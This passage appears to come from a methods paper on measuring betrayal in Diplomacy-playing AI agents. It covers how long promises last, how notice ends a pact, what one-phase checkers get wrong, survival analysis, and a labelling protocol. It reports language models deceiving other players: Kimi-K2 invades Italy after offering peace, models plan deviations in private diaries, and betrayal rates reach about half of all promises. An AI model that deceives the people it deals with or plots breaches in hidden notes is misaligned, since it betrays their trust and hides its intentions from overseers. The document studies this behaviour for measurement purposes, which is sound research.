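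Kramár and colleagues also tuned a "Learned Deviator" to choose the best time to break its contracts against Sanctioning Agents. With peace contracts, it waited until turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won only 1.7 percent more often than the Sanctioning Agents and kept 99.8 percent of its contracts. Each renewal of a peace counts as a separate promise in that percentage, so it isn't comparable with a rate that counts a long peace once.

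| Rules | How long a peace lasts | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| DAIDE | Continuous | The victim can ask for an explanation and insist on ending the peace |
| Albert | A long time | Albert cancels all other agreements |
| Kramár and colleagues | One step | Depending on its type, the victim refuses further deals or works against the offender |

Human players who say "let's have peace" don't normally expect to repeat it before every move, so their agreements are closer to those of DAIDE and Albert. A checker can't treat these promises as one-step contracts just because one-step contracts are easier to check.

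### Ending a pact by notice

Suppose Germany tells France "Our pact is over" in the talks before the spring 1904 moves and attacks in that phase. If the pact ran through 1904, the attack still breaks it, because Germany promised peace until a certain date and only France could release Germany sooner. But if the pact has no end date and runs until notice, the message can end it, provided it comes in time.

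At a minimum, France needs time to read the notice and change its orders. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, if Germany sends notice in the first round of messages, France can still look for help from other powers. If the notice comes in the last round, France can't negotiate any more, but it hasn't chosen its orders yet, so it can still defend Burgundy.

Online games between people are less orderly, since Germany could send the message a minute before the deadline, while France is asleep. Bots have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Coding Press* notes that a DAIDE server may process a turn before the recipient of a message can ask it to wait. Albert avoids overlooking proposals by not telling the server to go ahead until it has answered them all or 25 seconds have passed. DAIDE also has a game option that stops all negotiation a set number of seconds before the movement deadline.

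Even if France reads the notice in time, it may not be able to do much. If it trusted the peace and sent its armies to Spain, they can't return to Burgundy in one move. So one could argue that Germany should have to wait at least one movement phase after giving notice.

Two legal rules show how differently people can fill this gap. One is Section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for business transactions in the United States. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Absence of specific time provisions; notice of termination*, a sales contract for repeated performances with no stated duration is valid for a reasonable time. Unless they have agreed otherwise, either party may terminate it at any time, but the other party must receive reasonable notification. No notification is necessary if the contract ends on an agreed event, as a pact "until Turkey is gone" would.

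By contrast, if a treaty between states says nothing about ending it, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from withdrawing unless the parties intended to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

Diplomacy players know that only one of them can win outright, so they presumably intend to be able to leave their pacts. Under both rules, Germany could then end the peace by giving notice, but the length of the wait would differ. If the wait were twelve months on the game calendar, Germany could give notice before the spring 1904 moves and be free in spring 1905. Hardly any player would announce an attack a year ahead, so this rule would turn almost every end of an alliance into a betrayal.

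The commercial rule fits the game better, especially its requirement that the other party receive notice. DAIDE is even more permissive, since it lets a bot override an earlier agreement with a one-sided statement and sets no waiting period.

| When Germany gives notice | Verdict on an attack in S1904M |
|---|---|
| Not at all, or too late for France to change its orders | Broken |
| In the same talks, early enough for France to change its orders | Expired, with a note about short notice |
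| Before an earlier movement phase | Expired |

Researchers who want a stricter rule can use the note to count the short-notice cases separately. The notice must also be clear and addressed to France. A remark to Italy that the peace won't last doesn't warn France, and neither does a plan in a language model's private diary.

### When the partner attacks first

If Germany attacks France during an open-ended peace, France shouldn't have to give notice before it fights back, because its own promise expires when Germany attacks. If Germany attacks in S1902M and France strikes back in F1902M, the checker marks Germany's promise as broken and France's as expired.

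Both players may also attack in the same phase. Neither knows the other's orders, so neither attack is a response to the other, and both players break their promises.

Albert's rule that an act of war cancels all other agreements goes further, and it seems reasonable for human players too. If France promises Germany support into Sweden and Germany then attacks France, nobody would expect France to keep its promise.

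Smaller breaches shouldn't have this effect. *Coding Press* also lists the failure to carry out an agreed order as a breach, but doesn't call it an act of war. If Germany fails to give promised support, France no longer owes what it offered in return, but it is still bound by a separate promise not to attack.

The checker has to determine who broke the pact first, which isn't always possible. If B in the forum thread had answered the disputed support with an attack, the verdict on B would depend on whether the support violated the pact. If both readings are reasonable, the checker should return "undetermined" for both players.

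### Inferring friendship from orders

Researchers can avoid choosing an end date by ignoring promises altogether. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 249 online games between people, with about 145,000 messages, and inferred friendships from the players' orders. A friendly act is support for the other player's unit. A hostile act is an invasion or support for the other player's enemy, which the forum members were arguing about. Two players who bounce off each other in an empty province don't count as hostile, because allies sometimes do this on purpose.

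A stable friendship has to meet three conditions:

- It contains at least two consecutive friendly acts, with each player helping the other.
- It spans at least three seasons, counting spring and fall as one season each.
- No more than five seasons pass between two friendly acts.

A friendship of this kind counts as a betrayal if it ends with at least two hostile acts. The player who commits the first one is the betrayer.

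For example, suppose Germany supports France in S1902M, France supports Germany in F1902M, and Germany supports France again in S1903M. If Germany then attacks France in F1903M and S1904M, it has betrayed France, even if they had agreed to peace only through S1903M and Germany had kept its word. But if Germany promises peace in S1901M and attacks in F1901M, it has not betrayed France, because the two never had an established friendship.

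The method therefore measures the end of cooperation, not broken promises. It also can't detect a peace in which two players leave each other alone, because such a peace produces no support orders.

Niculae and colleagues found that older friendships were more stable. A friendship had a 35 percent chance of ending after two seasons, but a 23 percent chance if the players had helped each other for ten or more. So players don't usually treat an understanding as worthless just because it is old, which is a reason against very short default horizons.

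They also found that in friendships that would end in betrayal, the future victim used more planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter", than the future betrayer. These word counts don't show that betrayers avoid giving dates, but they do suggest a reason not to excuse vague promises too easily. A checker that ignored undated promises might miss more of those made by players who were about to attack.

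The five-season limit could also keep a promise of peace "until notice" from running forever. An attack without notice breaks the promise if it comes within five movement phases of the last time the two players confirmed their peace, in words or by giving support. If the attack comes later, the verdict is undetermined. Niculae and colleagues chose the limit for gaps between supports, so it is a convenient number rather than a measured lifetime for promises. Similarly, a legal contract with no fixed duration sometimes ends by itself when the parties have been inactive for some time, according to *Sales and Leases Outline*.

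Under this limit, Germany broke the peace in the example at the start of this section. It attacked in spring 1904, four movement phases after the agreement, without giving notice.

### The French invasion of Italy

The same defaults give different verdicts on the peace that Kimi-K2, playing France, offered Italy in F1906M. Italy met France's terms, and France invaded in S1908M.

Even the first phase of the peace is open to interpretation. France may have owed Italy peace from F1906M, while the armies were withdrawing, or only from S1907M, when it could see that Italy had complied. The table shows the verdict for both readings.

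| Default horizon | Peace starts in F1906M | Peace starts in S1907M |
|---|---|---|
| Next movement phase | Expired | Expired |
| End of the game year | Expired | Expired |
| Two movement phases | Expired | Expired |
| Three movement phases | Expired | Broken |
| Four movement phases | Broken | Broken |
| Until notice | Broken | Broken |
| Until the stated reason ends | Broken if the Italian armies stayed back | Broken if the Italian armies stayed back |
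| No verdict | Undetermined | Undetermined |

If the peace started in S1907M and lasted for that game year, it expired in W1907A, and France invaded in the next phase. If it lasted three movement phases, whether France broke it depends on which of the two starting points the checker uses.

The stated reason was that Italy's armies in Tyrolia and Venice "stare at Munich". Unless those armies returned, France had no such reason to end the peace. Duffy and colleagues mention no later Italian threat.

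The wording of the offer also suggests a longer peace. France offered "peace with a secure Italian boot", and Italy would hardly have felt secure if it had expected the peace to end after one or two moves. Italy also gave up its forward positions and had to accept a French army in Tuscany, right next to Rome, which is a lot to concede for a few months without an attack.

Some evidence supports the other side. France never wrote "I won't attack you", and it proposed further talks about a demilitarized zone, so the terms may have been unfinished. It also threatened to take Munich, Venice and Trieste "by 1907" if Italy refused. Italy could have understood the peace as protection from that particular threat, in which case the protection would have ended with 1907. But 1907 was the deadline for France's threatened conquest of the three centers, not a limit on how long it would leave Italy alone.

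"Broken" is therefore the better verdict, as Duffy and colleagues concluded. But that doesn't show that Kimi-K2 was lying in 1906. The diary entry they quote, about moving from Tuscany to Rome, dates from when the army was already in Tuscany, so the model could have made the offer sincerely and changed its plan later.

Their automatic tracker would not have caught this betrayal, because it compares the F1906M messages only with the F1906M orders. The verdict also assumes that France never gave notice. If France told Italy that the peace was over while Italy could still change its spring 1908 orders, the promise had expired.

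## How the choice of time scope changes measured betrayal rates

The tracker built by Duffy and colleagues and an earlier one by Wongkamjan and colleagues both check promises only against the next set of orders. One study reports betrayal rates of around 1 percent and the other reports rates of up to 51 percent. Neither figure is the share of promises that players broke before the promises expired.

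### Looking for the promised order

In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to know whether Cicero deceives people more than people deceive each other. They ran 24 games with two to four humans in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats.

Their checker works in three steps.

1. A parser turns each message into a formal notation and extracts the order that the sender intends to give. A player who agrees to a proposal counts as having promised the proposed order.
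2. The checker collects the sender's final orders for that turn.
3. If the promised order isn't among them, the checker marks the commitment as broken.

The formula is short:

BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise

Here a is the promised order, A is the set of the sender's final orders, and 1 means a broken commitment. The formula has no term for time, so it treats every promise as due immediately. Read literally, it also covers only promises to act, since a promise to stay out of Burgundy specifies no order that could appear in A. The detector must still handle some promises not to act, because it flagged a French player who agreed to keep Burgundy clear and then moved there.

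By this measure, humans broke a commitment in 1.5 percent of their messages to other humans and in 1.2 percent of their messages to Cicero. Cicero broke one in 0.76 percent of its messages to humans. These rates look small because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided by all messages, including the many that contain no promise.

To test the detector, they had experts read about 4,800 of the messages and decide which were lies.

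| | Detector: broken commitment | Detector: no broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts: not a lie | 19 | 4,745 |

The detector flagged 39 messages, and the experts judged 20 of them to be lies, so its precision was 0.51. The experts found 28 lies in total, so its recall was 0.71. Both figures are rough because they come from few cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for recall is about 0.53 to 0.85.

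The experts were also judging something slightly different from what the detector measures, because they were looking for lies rather than broken promises. Lies and broken promises often coincide, but a player can make a promise honestly, then change plans and break it. The French player in Burgundy, who had marked the agreement as truthful, may have done this. Even a checker that judged every promise correctly would therefore sometimes disagree with the experts.

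Wongkamjan and colleagues explain the errors in several ways:

- The parser misreads some messages. Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy answered that it would if an attack dislodged its unit. The parser took this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector reported a breach when Italy didn't go there.
- Short answers such as "Sure" can lead the parser to invent a move.
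- The detector covers moves and misses promises about relationships. When a human playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Turkey and then deceived it, the detector found nothing.
- It looks back only as far as the previous message. In a longer conversation, France and Germany agreed to demilitarize their border, and Germany moved into the Ruhr that same turn without setting off the detector.

None of these explanations mentions timing, but the Italian example also has a timing problem. Italy promised a retreat, which it could order only after the movement phase, and only if an attack dislodged the unit. Even with a perfect translation, the formula would have been checked against the movement orders, which can't include a retreat. If the unit was never dislodged, the correct verdict would have been "lapsed".

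### Two judges and the next set of orders

Duffy and colleagues replaced the parser with a language model a year later. In their promise study, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Small each played eight games, always as France. Two copies of GPT-4o served as judges.

The first judge reports whether each message contains a promise, along with the promise's type, wording and specificity, and the judge's confidence. If a message contains several possible promises, only the one with the highest confidence counts. A message that combines a clear offer of support with a vaguer offer of peace is therefore likely to enter the data as a promise of support.

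The second judge compares the promises with the next set of orders and returns "kept" as true or false, along with a reason for any betrayal, a confidence score and an explanation. Under its prompt, direct attacks, support for someone else's attack, and failure to give promised help count as betrayals.

Neither prompt has a field for how long a promise lasts. The first prompt lets the judge call a promise conditional, but the second has no option for a promise whose condition never came true, so the judge has to mark expired, lapsed and undetermined promises as true or false.

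The average betrayal rate ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2. The differences between types of promise were larger:

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defense | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Offense | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

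Neutrality promises commit a player to restraint, while offense and support promises commit a player to action. The defense category includes both kinds, because the prompt groups non-aggression pacts with promises of protection.

Duffy and colleagues checked the reliability of the judging on 50 messages, using GPT-4o at three temperatures (settings for how random its answers are). The judges gave the same answer 84 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.5. The formula is:

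κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 84 percent observed agreement, a kappa of 0.5 implies that the judges would have agreed 68 percent of the time by chance. That would happen if, for example, there were two possible answers and every judge gave the more common one in 80 percent of cases, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The check compares GPT-4o only with itself. If the model always treats a promise as applying to the coming orders, all three judges will make the same mistake and agree perfectly.

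The version Duffy and colleagues published in the 2026 AAAI proceedings has the same judges, number of games, betrayal rates and kappa as the earlier version. Both versions link to the public code, and the newer one also links to a dataset of results. The code may change after publication, so anyone reusing the tracker should read its current prompts. A newer judge than GPT-4o might be more consistent, but it would still return a duration only if prompted for one.

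### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose Germany tells France before the spring 1902 moves, "I'll support you into Belgium in the fall." Germany then gives no support in S1902M, which is consistent with its promise. The formula of Wongkamjan and colleagues still counts the promise as broken because there is no support order in S1902M, even if Germany gives the support in F1902M.

Suppose that in the same talks Germany promises France peace through 1903, then attacks in S1903M. A one-phase test compares the promise only with the S1902M orders, finds no attack and marks the promise as kept. The attack a year later breaks the promise, but the test doesn't count it as a betrayal.

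The first error makes players look less honest about promises of action, and the second makes them look more honest about promises of restraint, so the two don't cancel out. Duffy and colleagues found that all four models broke promises of support and offense far more often than promises of neutrality, and they suggest that the models understand which promises would restrict them most. But a one-phase test would push the measured rates in the same direction even if the models had no such understanding.

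A hypothetical player illustrates how large the effect could be. The player makes 100 promises of support, 80 for the coming moves and 20 for a later phase, and keeps three quarters of each group. The player also makes 100 pacts that each last four movement phases. In each of those phases, every pact that is still intact has a 15 percent chance of being broken by the player.

| | Really broken | Broken according to a one-phase test |
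|---|---|---|
| Support | 25% | 40% |
| Pacts | 48% | 15% |

This player breaks pacts almost twice as often as promises of support, but the test would show the opposite. In the support row, the test counts 20 of the 80 promises due at once as broken, along with all 20 due later.

Whether the published results contain errors of this size is unknown. Neither study measured how often a promise was meant for a later phase, or how often a player broke a pact after the test had ended. There are also reasons to think that the errors could be smaller than in the example:

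- GPT-4o might notice the words "in the fall" and return "kept" in spring, although Germany hasn't done anything yet. This avoids a false accusation but credits Germany with keeping a promise that wasn't due.
- Players repeat themselves. If Germany confirms the peace just before attacking, a one-phase test catches the breach through the repeated message.
- Many messages probably do concern the coming moves, for which one phase is the right scope.

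Invalid orders and impossible promises can also raise the betrayal rates for support and offense promises, so the gap between promise types may not come from timing alone. One advantage of a one-phase test is that it almost never counts moves made after a pact has expired as betrayals.

Differences in the types of promises the models made explain little of the gap between their betrayal rates. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were offensive, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, with its own betrayal rate for each type unchanged, its overall rate would have been about 48 percent instead of 51. Most of the gap therefore comes from the models betraying promises of the same type at different rates. That could still be due to timing if, say, one model made more promises about later phases.

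### Why longer scopes give higher rates

The 48 percent in the invented example comes from a simple formula. If the chance of a breach in each movement phase is h, the chance that a pact is broken within k phases is:

1 − (1 − h)^k

If h, the chance that a pact is broken in each phase, is 15 percent, the chance that it survives four phases is 0.85^4, or about 52 percent, so about 48 percent of pacts are broken. For promises of action, a longer scope lowers the measured betrayal rate instead. If the promiser has a 40 percent chance of giving the promised support in each phase until it does so, the share of promises broken over k phases is 0.6^k.

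| Movement phases in the scope | Pacts broken | Promises of support broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 36% |
| 3 | 39% | 22% |
| 4 | 48% | 13% |

The players behave the same way in every row, but a researcher who changes the default horizon from one movement phase to four would report three times as many broken pacts.

A real player's chance of breaking a pact changes over time. In the human games that Niculae and colleagues studied, older friendships were less likely to end than newer ones, so the share of broken pacts would probably rise more slowly in later phases than it does in the table. The chance may rise again near the end of a game, as it did for the agent that Kramár and colleagues tuned to choose when to break a pact.

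If two models break their pacts at different times, the time horizon can determine which one looks more honest, and a ranking based on one horizon would hide this. Suppose model A breaks 20 percent of its pacts in the first movement phase and none after that, while model B breaks 8 percent of its remaining pacts in each phase. After one phase, A has broken 20 percent and B 8 percent. After three phases, A is still at 20 percent but B has reached 22 percent, and after four B has reached 28 percent.

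Publishing a one-phase rate for pacts as a breach rate per phase is acceptable, but the rate becomes misleading when readers take it for the share of pacts that players eventually break.

### Pacts that the game cuts short

A longer horizon creates a new problem because some games end before the pact expires. Suppose a game stops after 1908, and two players agree to an open-ended peace before the fall 1907 moves. With a horizon of four movement phases, the pact should run through S1909M, but the game has only three of those phases left. If neither player attacks the other by then, the checker can confirm that the pact held for three phases but can't determine whether it would have held for the fourth.

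If observation stops after a pact has gone three phases without a breach, counting the pact as kept is too generous, and leaving it out discards three phases of evidence. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids both problems by counting each pact for as long as the researcher could observe it. A pact is called censored if observation stops before any breach occurs.

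Suppose players make 20 pacts. In the first movement phase, they break 2 of them. The games then end for 3 of the unbroken pacts, which leaves 15. In the second movement phase, players break 3 of those 15.

| Phase | Pacts observed | Broken | Share that survive the phase | Dropped out afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 2 | 18/20 = 0.9 | 3 |
| Second | 15 | 3 | 12/15 = 0.8 | 0 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance that a pact survives both phases is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so players break an estimated 28 percent of pacts within two phases. In general, the estimate is the product of 1 − d/n over all phases up to the horizon, where n is the number of pacts under observation in a phase and d is the number that players break in that phase.

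Counting the three cut-off pacts as kept would give a betrayal rate of 25 percent (5 of 20), while leaving them out would give 29 percent (5 of 17). The difference is small here, but it grows when many games end early or the horizon is long.

The method assumes that the pacts that drop out would have fared like the ones that stay. This is reasonable if the organizer fixed the end of the game in advance, as Duffy and colleagues did by choosing 1925. It's less reasonable when one player's victory ends the game, because the winner may have been about to attack its last ally, or may no longer have needed to.

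Withdrawal by notice clearly violates the assumption. If Germany tells France that the peace is over and attacks in the same phase, the checker should treat the pact as expired. But Germany gave notice because it was about to attack. Treating the withdrawal as a neutral drop-out assumes that, without the notice, Germany would have been as peaceful as players who were happy with their pacts.

Suppose the three drop-outs in the example were all withdrawals by notice. The 28 percent figure then estimates the share of pacts that players would have broken if nobody could give notice and those three players had behaved like everyone else. If all three would have attacked anyway, the share would be 8 out of 20, or 40 percent.

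It is better to report notice as a separate outcome. After two phases, players have broken 25 percent of the pacts, ended 15 percent by notice and kept 60 percent going. A reader can then see that a model with few broken pacts may still attack its allies after giving notice, which is more honest than breaking its word but not much better for them.

Promises that expire because the partner attacks need similar care. If France breaks the peace first, Germany's promise expires before we can see whether Germany would have kept it. France may have attacked because it saw German armies gathering on the border, so we can't assume the expiry is unrelated to Germany's intentions either.

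### How far ahead Cicero planned

When a pact is long, it may also be unclear whether the player had any plan for its later phases. Researchers can partly answer this for Cicero, because its messages depended on explicit plans. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) calls these plans "intents". Each one is a set of orders for the sender and the recipient, and the language model writes its message to fit those orders.

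An intent covers the current turn through the next movement turn. For a message sent before the fall 1901 moves, it covers those moves (F1901M), any retreats, the winter adjustments (W1901A) and the spring 1902 moves (S1902M). A message sent before the spring moves could draw on plans for both spring and fall.

Cicero's full planning procedure produced only the orders for the current turn. A model trained to imitate human players filled in the most likely orders for later turns. According to Brown and colleagues, this shortcut saved time, and finding the best later orders matters less because the future state of the board is very uncertain.

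Diplomacy experts also wrote sample messages to improve the style of Cicero's openings. In one, Austria offers Germany a demilitarized zone in Tyrolia and Bohemia with no end date. In another, Austria offers to try to get Turkey a center "this year". An intent in spring 1901 covers both movement phases of that year, but not moves into Tyrolia in 1903, which the open-ended offer to Germany could also rule out.

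If Cicero promised peace until 1904 and attacked in 1903, its intents from the time of the promise couldn't show whether it had planned the attack, because they would contain no orders for 1903. A researcher can use intents to study whether Cicero meant what it wrote about the next one or two moves, but should judge a longer promise only by the later orders.

Brown and colleagues also used a one-turn test to prepare Cicero's training data. They wanted to train one model on players whose messages matched their orders, so they estimated how likely a player would be to write something like "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5 percent of turns with the highest scores. This method can find lies without parsing promises because it relies on the victim's likely reaction. But it compares the messages of one turn with the actions of that turn, so a peace that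 breaks down a year later wouldn't count against the messages that created it.

### Experiments in which a promise lasts one round

Some researchers avoid the problem of time scope by choosing games in which a promise can cover only one decision. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six short games, each played once. In one, players share a lake and decide how many fish to catch, and the stock collapses if the total is too high. Each player has a public announcement, such as "3 fish", and then chooses an action in private. An action that differs from the announcement counts as a lie.

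The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases on average. Each announcement concerns one choice and each game ends after that choice, so no one has to interpret a phrase like "for now". The formula is almost the same as that of Wongkamjan and colleagues, but here it measures exactly the period that each promise covers.

The 56.6 percent still isn't comparable with the Diplomacy rates, because the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same temptations. They argue that a model that ignores an assigned promise would probably ignore its own, but this hasn't been tested.

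One part of their method would be useful in Diplomacy. They work out in advance which deviations are possible in each situation and who would gain from them, then calculate rates only over situations where someone could gain from a deviation. This prevents a model from appearing trustworthy just because a game gave it no reason to deviate. The rule that a promise lapses when no phase could test it has the same purpose.

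In a second set of experiments, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues) had models play ten rounds and write a private plan before each announcement. When the models broke their word, they had mostly planned it beforehand. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan contained the deviation in more than 90 percent of cases. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another.

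Although these games have ten rounds, each announcement covers only the next action. In a comparable Diplomacy experiment, researchers would have to ask the player for its plan when it makes the pact and again before every later move. They could then tell whether a model planned its attack from the start or changed its plan in the third phase.

Models in mixed groups also disagreed about whether an announcement was binding, which produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. If models disagree about whether a promise about a single action is binding, they may well disagree about how long an undated peace lasts.

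Deception rates are also hard to compare when agents converse freely. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues let copies of GPT-5.4 exchange free-form messages while gathering resources in a simulated world. Deception appeared in 28.65 percent of messages when all agents had compatible goals, and in 21.65 percent when they were competing. These are rates per message, so they are more comparable to the 1 percent from Wongkamjan and colleagues than to the 51 percent for Kimi-K2. Even the comparison with Wongkamjan and colleagues is shaky, because the games and the definitions of deception differ.

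### A protocol for testing a checker

Before publishing a betrayal rate for Diplomacy, researchers should find out how well people agree on the time scope of promises. A few hundred messages are enough to do this.

A random sample of messages contains few breaches. In the sample that Wongkamjan and colleagues used, a checker that never reported a breach would have matched the experts on 4,764 of 4,792 messages, only one fewer than their detector did. The researchers should therefore choose a sample with enough promises of each kind, including those with clear dates, vague dates and no dates. They can then weight the results to match the full set of messages.

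At least two people who know the game first label the time scope of each promise. They read the promise, the conversation before it and the board at that moment, but don't see any later orders. Working separately, they write down the first and last phase the promise covers. They can also enter "no end date" or list several readings.

The simplest measures of agreement on scope are how often the labelers choose the same first phase and how often they choose the same last phase. It also helps to measure how far apart their choices are. If one labeler reads "for the next year" as slots 7 to 11 and another as slots 7 to 14, they share five of eight slots, an overlap of 0.63. "No end date" should be its own category, because an arbitrary slot number would distort the average.

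Next, the labelers see the orders and decide whether the player broke the promise, first using their own time scope and then using one they have agreed on. If they agree much more often in the second round, their different time scopes were the main source of disagreement. If they don't, they probably disagree about what counts as a breach, such as whether an attack that bounces is one.

Measuring only agreement on verdicts would hide most of the disagreement about when pacts end. Two labelers can differ by two years on a pact's end date and still reach the same verdict, as long as nobody attacks during those two years. Because most pacts involve no attack in most phases, agreement on verdicts could be very high even if the labelers chose end dates almost at random.

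**Uneven labels need an agreement measure that can handle them.** In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) labeled messages for tactics such as apologies and reassurance. Most tactics were either rare or very common, so they used Gwet's AC1, which depends less than some other measures on how evenly the labels occur. Three experts labeled 128 messages and reached an average AC1 of 0.678.

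The choice of agreement measure can change the score a great deal. For two labels, AC1 calculates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of one label. If GPT-4o's answers in the reliability check of Duffy and colleagues were split 80 to 20, chance agreement would be 0.32 under AC1 and 0.68 under kappa. AC1 would then be about 0.76, although kappa is 0.5. A paper should report the raw agreement and the split between labels so readers can calculate either measure.

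A language model acting as the checker should go through the same two stages as the human labelers, with separate outputs for scope and verdict, so that its answers can be compared with theirs. Li and colleagues found that instructions and worked examples considerably raised a model's agreement with experts, so the prompt should include examples of phrases such as "until 1904" and "for now". They also found that crowd workers agreed with the experts less than the language models did, which is a reason to recruit experienced players for the labeling.

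**The researchers should publish several betrayal rates.** Where a promise has clear dates, those dates apply. For the rest, the researchers should choose at least three default horizons before they look at the orders, then calculate the rate under each. The next movement phase, four movement phases and "until notice" would cover a wide range. The table shows how the results might look for 100 invented promises of restraint, all of which the player had a chance to break.

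| Default horizon | Kept or expired | Broken | Undetermined | Possible betrayal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next movement phase | 85 | 12 | 3 | 12–15% |
| Four movement phases | 66 | 27 | 7 | 27–34% |
| Until notice | 51 | 33 | 16 | 33–49% |

The low end of each range in the last column counts undetermined promises as not broken, and the high end counts them as broken. Without the undetermined share, a reader would see 33 percent in the bottom row and not know that the rate could be almost half. If one model ranks above another in all three rows and their ranges don't overlap, the ranking doesn't depend on the horizon. If the order changes between rows, the researchers should report that instead of picking one row.

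Promises of action need a separate table because a longer time scope lowers their betrayal rate. Both tables should show how many promises lapsed and how many pacts ended by notice or were cut short by the end of a game.

Promises from the same game aren't independent, since one big betrayal can break several at once. To estimate the uncertainty in the betrayal rate, the researchers should repeatedly draw whole games at random from their data and recalculate the rate each time. With eight games per model, the intervals may be wide.

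The researchers should publish the first and last slot of every promise next to the slot of the first contrary order. Anyone who prefers a horizon of six movement phases can then calculate the betrayal rate without rereading the messages.
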